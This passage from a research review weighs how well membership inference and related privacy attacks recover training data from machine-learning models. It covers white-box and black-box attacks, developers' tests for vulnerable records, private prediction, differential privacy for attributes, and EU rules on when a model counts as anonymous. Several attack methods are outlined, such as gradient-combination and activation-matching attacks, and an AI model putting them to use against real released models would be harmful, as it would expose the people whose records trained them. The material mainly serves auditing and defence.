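where L(θ) is the total loss on the training records and T is the amount of randomness in training. Adding a record with loss ℓ(θ) multiplies this expression by exp(−ℓ(θ)/T). To judge whether the record was in the training data, the attacker compares its loss with its typical loss in models that did not train on it. The weights matter only through ℓ(θ), and a black-box attacker can calculate that from the confidence scores.

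Cretu and colleagues object that other researchers have found white-box attacks to be at least ten percentage points more accurate than black-box ones. The derivation could still be correct, because the black-box attacks in those comparisons may not have been the best possible. Even if it is, the weights could still help in practice, because attackers can only estimate a record's typical loss and the weights might make up for a poor estimate.

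Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, dispute the assumption, which suits a special training method that adds carefully designed noise and takes ever smaller steps. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent, which takes steps of a substantial size, each based on a small batch of records. For this method, Suri and colleagues derive a different probability for the final weights. This probability also depends on the gradients and on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradients change as the weights change. The best attack then needs access to the weights to measure how strongly a record affects them and whether it moves them in the same direction as the other records do.

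Their derivation has assumptions of its own, including that removing one record leaves the curvature unchanged. They also compared an attack based on the derivation, the Inverse Hessian Attack, with the black-box likelihood ratio attack using 127 shadow models. On shopping records, the Inverse Hessian Attack identified 13.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.7% for the likelihood ratio attack. On a task with handwritten digits, it did slightly worse than the likelihood ratio attack.

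The Inverse Hessian Attack is more a tool for auditors than a threat, since it requires every other record in the training data and does much worse without them. On a smaller set of shopping records, it had an AUC of 0.791, compared with 0.737 for a black-box attack with the same knowledge, so this knowledge does not seem to explain its success. The attack also needs a table with one entry for every pair of weights, which limits the exact version to very small networks. Suri and colleagues say it remains unclear how much the best white-box attack outperforms the best black-box one.

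Later attacks avoid misalignment by not using shadow models. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025) write in *ImpMIA* that existing white-box attacks still lag behind the best black-box ones at very low false positive rates. Their attack uses a theoretical result that the weights of certain trained networks are approximately a weighted sum of gradients from the training records. The attacker takes a pool of candidate records, finds the combination of their gradients that best reproduces the weights, and labels the records with large coefficients as members. This attack beat both black-box and white-box attacks when the attacker had only the weights and a pool that contained the training data. The best black-box attacks did much worse when the attacker did not know how the developer had trained the model, so the weights mainly helped by making up for that missing knowledge.

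Cretu and colleagues left transformers, the architecture behind many recent models, to future work. In *LeakBoost*, Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) included a transformer image classifier among their targets. Their attacker starts with random noise and adjusts it until it produces nearly the same activations inside the target model as the photograph being tested, then passes the resulting image to an existing gradient-based attack. This raised the AUC from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88, with especially large gains on the transformer. White-box attacks can therefore work on transformers, although they did not test re-alignment.

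Reviews of the field still disagree about how much white-box access helps an attacker. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) treats black-box attacks as nearly as effective as white-box ones, because the best strategy depends mainly on the loss. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) holds that attackers can infer more when they can see gradients, weights or activations. The experiments favour the second view for the attacks people can run today, but the advantage varies widely between models.

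### Consequences for releasing models

Developers who put a model on phones or publish its weights cannot rely on black-box tests to measure the privacy risk. For the Tiny-ImageNet model, a black-box test would have given an AUC of 0.585, while an attacker with the weights could reach about 0.69. Keeping a model inside an app does little to protect its weights. Researchers have extracted models from iPhone and Android apps, and in 2021 someone reverse-engineered Apple's NeuralHash model shortly after Apple announced plans to use it to detect child abuse images.

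Some developers release a model without its last layer, so that others can use its internal representations of images for their own tasks. Attackers then cannot calculate the loss or its gradients and have only activations. A developer who tested such a model with ordinary shadow models would wrongly conclude that it was safe. However, the AUC of 0.813 on the small CIFAR10 network probably overstates this risk, because top-down matching starts from the weights of the missing layer. Matching by activations, which does not need that layer, gave an AUC of 0.652 on the same network and about 0.67 on VGG16.

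Fine-tuning, or continuing to train an existing model on new data, may make attacks easier. If the base model is public, the attacker can start every shadow model from the target's starting weights and hardly needs to re-align them. On the small CIFAR10 network, attackers who knew the starting weights reached an AUC of 0.857 using all the last-layer information, almost as high as the auditor's 0.860. Publishing the random seed of a model trained from scratch could give attackers the same advantage if they can reproduce the starting weights from it. Cretu and colleagues tested shared random starting weights, not models fine-tuned from a public base, so the size of the risk for fine-tuned models remains to be measured.

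## Testing models and limiting leakage before release, 2024 to 2026

A developer deciding whether to release a model knows much more than an attacker, because the developer has the training data and can watch and repeat the training run. From 2024, de Montjoye and his co-authors published several methods that use this advantage to find the records a model exposes, or to limit what its predictions reveal about them.

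### Testing the model that will be released

To measure the risk to one record, researchers usually train hundreds of models, half of them with the record, and test how well an attack can tell which models were trained on it. Each model's other training records are a random sample from a large pool. Guépin, Krčo and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, object that a developer releases one model, trained on one dataset. Outliers are usually most at risk, and whether a record is an outlier depends on the other records in the dataset. One sample of 1,000 people might include a single 95-year-old, while another might include six.

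Their alternative keeps the rest of the dataset fixed:

1. Train half of the models on the real training data, each from different starting weights.
2. Train the other half on the same data, but swap the record under test for another one from the pool.
3. Run the attack on all the models and calculate its AUC or true positive rate for that record.

They used the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues to compare the two tests on a network for CIFAR10 photographs and a small network that predicts a salary bracket from census records. With high-risk records defined as those for which the attack's AUC is above 0.8, the usual test missed 40% of the high-risk photographs and all of the high-risk census records. With a true positive rate above 60% as the criterion, it missed 67% of the high-risk photographs and 58% of the high-risk census records.

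These are shares of the high-risk records, which may be few. The true positive rates were also measured at high false positive rates, 10% for the photographs and 30% for the census records. Some of the disagreement between the two tests is noise. On the census network, their AUCs typically differed by 0.05, and repeating a test changed its AUC by about 0.02.

Guépin and colleagues think the usual test measures a record's average risk across many datasets. If so, the correlation between the two tests' results should equal the standard deviation of the usual test's results divided by the standard deviation of the new test's results. For AUC, the correlation was 0.88 and the ratio 0.81 on photographs, while the correlation was 0.68 and the ratio 0.75 on census records. The match is rough but supports their explanation, which also implies that the usual test overstates the risk to some records.

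The choice of test matters more when the attacker knows a lot. In an experiment with a synthetic data generator, the researchers gave the attacker all the training records and withheld only whether the target was among them. The attack's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.79 in the new test, but only to 0.64 in the usual one.

The new test takes too much computation to run on every record. It used 256 models for the photographs and 500 for the census records, and the half that leave out a given record are useful only for testing that record.

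### Finding vulnerable records from the training run

In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024), Pollock, Shilov and colleagues found a way to identify vulnerable records with much less computation. Attackers need shadow models to tell memorised records from easy ones, but a developer can look at how the loss fell during training. The loss on an easy record drops early, while the loss on a memorised outlier stays high for a long time before it falls. Shilov presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2025.

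The method has three steps:

1. Save the loss on every training record after each epoch, which is one pass through the training data.
2. For each record, subtract the 25th percentile of its saved losses from the 75th percentile.
3. Rank the records by this difference, with the largest first.

Suppose an easy record has losses of 1.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 over five epochs, and an outlier has 3.0, 2.5, 1.9, 0.6 and 0.02. Both end near zero, but the easy record's score is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, and the outlier's is 2.5 − 0.6 = 1.9.

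To test the ranking, Pollock and colleagues trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR10 photographs and attacked it with the likelihood ratio attack, using 256 shadow models. They called a photograph vulnerable if the attack identified it at a false positive rate of 0.1%. By this definition, 2,435 photographs, or about 10%, were vulnerable.

| Photographs flagged by the ranking | Share of flagged photographs that were vulnerable | Share of vulnerable photographs flagged |
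|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 92% | 9% |
| Top 5% | 76% | 39% |
| Top 10% | 60% | 61% |
| Top 20% | 42% | 86% |

Ranking by final loss did far worse, with only 21% of the top 1% vulnerable. Of the top 1% ranked by the new method, 94% and 97% were vulnerable on two other image collections, and 79% were vulnerable on a smaller network.

The method identifies vulnerable photographs nearly as well as a low-compute attack that uses two shadow models. Of the 1% of photographs it ranked most vulnerable, 93% were vulnerable to at least one of three strong attacks, compared with 96% for the shadow-model attack. Saving the losses added no measurable time to training. If the developer trains on randomly altered copies of the images, the extra calculation adds about 20% to training time. Outsiders gain little from the method because they do not have the losses.

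A developer cannot tell from a ranking where to stop, or whether the model is safe at all. Pollock and colleagues suggest that the average score might indicate a model's overall risk, but in their own results for three networks trained on CIFAR10, the one with the highest average score was the least vulnerable to the attack.

The ranking also gave high scores to some photographs that the attack confidently classified as non-members. The ranking performed much worse when the developer clipped each record's influence during training, a step in the usual method for differential privacy. Of the photographs ranked in the top 5%, only 37% were vulnerable with mild clipping and 15% with stricter clipping, though there were also fewer vulnerable photographs to find.

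A developer can remove the flagged records or retrain with differential privacy. Removing records can make some of the remaining ones more vulnerable, but Pollock and colleagues cite earlier work in which overall risk still fell.

### Adding less noise to predictions

The usual way to train with differential privacy is to clip each record's influence and add noise at every step. This protects the finished model and everything anyone computes from it. Another option is private prediction, in which the developer trains without noise, keeps the model on a server and adds noise to its answers.

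Suppose a classifier outputs 0 or 1. In the worst case, one training record could flip the answer, so the standard method adds enough noise to hide a change of 1. With ε = 1, this noise flips about 30% of answers. With ε = 0.1, it flips about 48%, which makes the answers almost random.

For most inputs, no single training record could change the model's prediction. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to prove this for a particular prediction, which then needs less noise to protect privacy. De Montjoye and Shilov are among the co-authors, and the paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2025.

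The method has to account for every dataset that differs from the real one by up to k added and k removed records. Retraining on all of them is impossible, so it keeps a range for each weight instead:

1. Start training from fixed weights, so that each range contains a single value.
2. For each batch of records, calculate how far each record could push each weight, given the current ranges. Cap every push at a fixed limit.
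3. Assume the worst case, in which the k most influential records are missing and k unknown records push as hard as the cap allows. Widen the ranges to cover it.
4. After training, run the input through the network with the ranges in place of the weights. If every possible output gives the same answer, no change of up to k records can alter it.

The developer repeats this for several values of k. The noise cannot simply drop to zero when the proof succeeds, because the amount of noise would then depend on the data and could itself reveal something. Wicker and colleagues use a 2007 technique that reduces the noise gradually. If k is the smallest number for which the proof fails, the noise in one version of the method is proportional to

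(6/ε) × exp(−εk/3).

With ε = 1, this noise flips about 37% of answers when k is 5, which is worse than the standard method. It flips 13% when k is 10 and 0.5% when k is 20. The method therefore helps most when many records would have to change before the answer did.

The researchers tested it on retinal scans. They trained a small network on some of the scans, which they treated as public, then fine-tuned its last layers on 7,754 private scans that showed an eye condition called drusen. For small values of k, they could prove that well over 90% of the test predictions were safe. The model stayed accurate at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the standard noise allowed.

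Even before noise is added, a lower cap on each record's influence on training allows more proofs but makes the model less accurate. Accuracy on the drusen scans ranged from about 60% to 86%. Longer training weakens the proofs because the ranges keep widening. Each run takes two to four times as long as normal training, and fewer than ten runs are usually enough.

None of this protects the weights, because the noise is added to the answers. Someone with a copy of the model can run it without the noise and use white-box attacks. The method suits a hospital that answers queries from its own server, but not one that puts the model in an app. Even on a server, each answer has its own ε, and these add up when someone asks many questions. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), a follow-up paper, notes that private prediction has usually given a worse balance of privacy and accuracy than private training,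 and presents the new bounds as a way to narrow the gap.

### Differential privacy for attributes

A developer who trains a model with differential privacy can still overstate the protection. Differential privacy does not hide correlations in the population, and the usual way of calculating ε is less informative about how well a person's attributes are protected than about how well their membership in the training data is protected.

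Most software calculates ε by comparing a dataset with a copy that has one record added or removed. This comparison is right when the secret is whether someone took part. But often the attacker already knows that a patient is in the data and wants to learn the diagnosis. In that case, the two datasets to compare both contain the patient, with different diagnoses.

Changing the diagnosis amounts to removing one record and adding another. Each step can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^ε, so the two together can change it by up to e^(2ε). For ε = 1, the limit rises from about 2.7 to 7.4.

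*Beyond Membership* (2026), presented at the ICLR conference, shows that the difference matters in practice. The researchers designed attacks that distinguish between two versions of a record. These attacks revealed more than the usual ε allows, but the results were consistent with an ε calculated for replacing a record. A developer who wants to protect diagnoses, or the labels used in fine-tuning, should therefore report the ε for replacement.

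### When a model counts as anonymous in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, so it matters to developers whether a trained model counts as anonymous. On 17 December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024. According to IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, the Board concluded that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous".

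According to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, a model is anonymous if there is only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data or obtain such data through queries. National regulators decide case by case and consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

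Developers have to support a claim of anonymity with evidence. In webinar slides from April 2025, the EDPB (2025) lists the attacks to test against:

- membership and attribute inference
- exfiltration, or extracting data from the model
- regurgitation, in which a model repeats its training data
- model inversion, which works back from a model's outputs to its inputs
- reconstruction of training records.

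Fox Rothschild's *How Anonymous Is Your AI Model* (2024) adds that reducing overfitting and using differential privacy also count in a developer's favour.

The list includes no attack on the training data as a whole, although the opinion cites the correlation attack of Creţu and colleagues. A developer could run every test on the list and still not know whether the model reveals that drug use is more common among patients in one area.

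The word "insignificant" sets no numerical threshold, so much depends on how regulators interpret the results of attacks. Pollock and colleagues read the opinion as making vulnerability to membership inference an important factor in whether a model is anonymous. Other researchers think such attacks are a poor guide to the real risk.

### How realistic membership attacks are

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, reviewed 13 attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They argue that an attack is a real threat only if it meets four conditions:

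- The model does not overfit much. Its accuracy on training records is at most ten percentage points higher than on new ones.
- The model is good enough to use, with accuracy within 5% of the best available.
- At least 95% of the records that the attack labels as members are members, even if only 10% of the candidates are.
- The attack costs much less than training the target model.

No attack met all four conditions. Only 16 of the 61 combinations met the reliability condition. Of the 37 with enough information to judge overfitting, only 7 involved a model that was both competitive and not badly overfitted. The likelihood ratio attack was reliable on most datasets, but the models it targeted were overfitted or uncompetitive, and it needed dozens or hundreds of shadow models.

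They also argue that membership inference cannot prove anything about a person's attributes. If the training data is a sample of the population, someone else might match the target's known details, so the target can plausibly deny being in it. If the data covers the whole population, everyone is already known to be in it, so there is nothing to infer. They conclude that developers often give up accuracy for unnecessary protection, which could be dangerous in medicine, and that regulators could consider relaxing the rules.

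The review shows that most published experiments are unrealistic, but it does not show that realistic models are safe. The argument about attributes is weaker. A national register of everyone with HIV covers all the patients but not the whole population, so learning that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis. The three researchers accept that membership alone can be sensitive in such cases.

De Montjoye had also rejected the argument about samples in the 2019 study of 15 demographic attributes. The AI Security and Privacy Lab summarises the study as concluding that incomplete datasets do not give participants plausible deniability. A record that matches a person on enough details is very unlikely to belong to someone else. The study concerned released datasets, but the same reasoning applies to a membership attacker who has a person's full record.

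The sceptics' stronger evidence comes from new experiments by Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. They gave the likelihood ratio attack 256 shadow models but trained the target models as a careful developer would. They used standard techniques against overfitting and, in some tests, started from a network already trained on a large public image collection. The attacker also had to choose the threshold using only the shadow models.

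The attack results in the table are for CIFAR10, at an intended false positive rate of 0.001%.

| Training method | Model's accuracy on new photographs | Members identified | Precision if 10% of candidates are members | Precision if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in earlier studies | 93.6% | 3.99% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 0.22% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Less overfitting, pretrained network | 97.0% | 0.08% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

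On this dataset, the safer models were also more accurate. An attack's precision depends heavily on how rare members are. Suppose an attack identifies 10% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 100 of 10,000 candidates are members. It correctly identifies 10 members but also mislabels about 10 of the 9,900 non-members, so about half of the candidates it labels as members are not.

Across 41 ways of training a model, the attack worked better when the average loss on new records was many times higher than on training records. Models were much less vulnerable when the average loss on new records was less than twice that on training records. Developers can compare the two losses to check a whole model quickly, which the loss-trace ranking does not let them do.

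Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure 12 times with different random seeds. At the strictest threshold, the attack flagged 4,833 photographs in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. They therefore question whether the attack's results should be treated as the correct answers when testing methods that need less computation, which is how Pollock and colleagues used them. The attack's ranking of photographs was more stable than the set it flagged, although the very top of the ranking still changed between runs.

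Pollock and colleagues had checked for this problem by training ten target models with different seeds. Of the photographs in the top 1% of their ranking, 96% were vulnerable in at least half of the models and 77% in all ten. So most of the photographs their method ranks highest are not vulnerable merely because of one training run. However, their networks were heavily overfitted, and the method has not yet been shown to work on models trained as carefully as the sceptics' models.

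The group justifies testing by the risk to the most vulnerable records rather than to the typical record. Pollock and colleagues concede that membership inference is often not a high risk in practice, because a real attacker may lack the full record or learn nothing sensitive from membership. They test with it because it is the easiest attack to carry out, and they assume that a model that resists it will also resist attribute inference and reconstruction. Guépin and colleagues add that outliers deserve the same protection as everyone else.

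From this point of view, someone whose record the released model exposes is no better off because another training run would have exposed different people. The test by Guépin and colleagues does not fully address this, because it stops averaging over datasets but still averages over starting weights, and the sceptics' results show that changing the seed can change which records are vulnerable. Loss traces avoid this problem because they come from the actual training run.

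Careful training also leaves some risk. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack still identified about 0.5% of the photographs used to train the safest CIFAR10 models, or about 130 of 25,000. It would also wrongly flag about 25 of every 25,000 photographs not used in training. The tests were black-box only, so they did not measure what an attacker could do with the weights.
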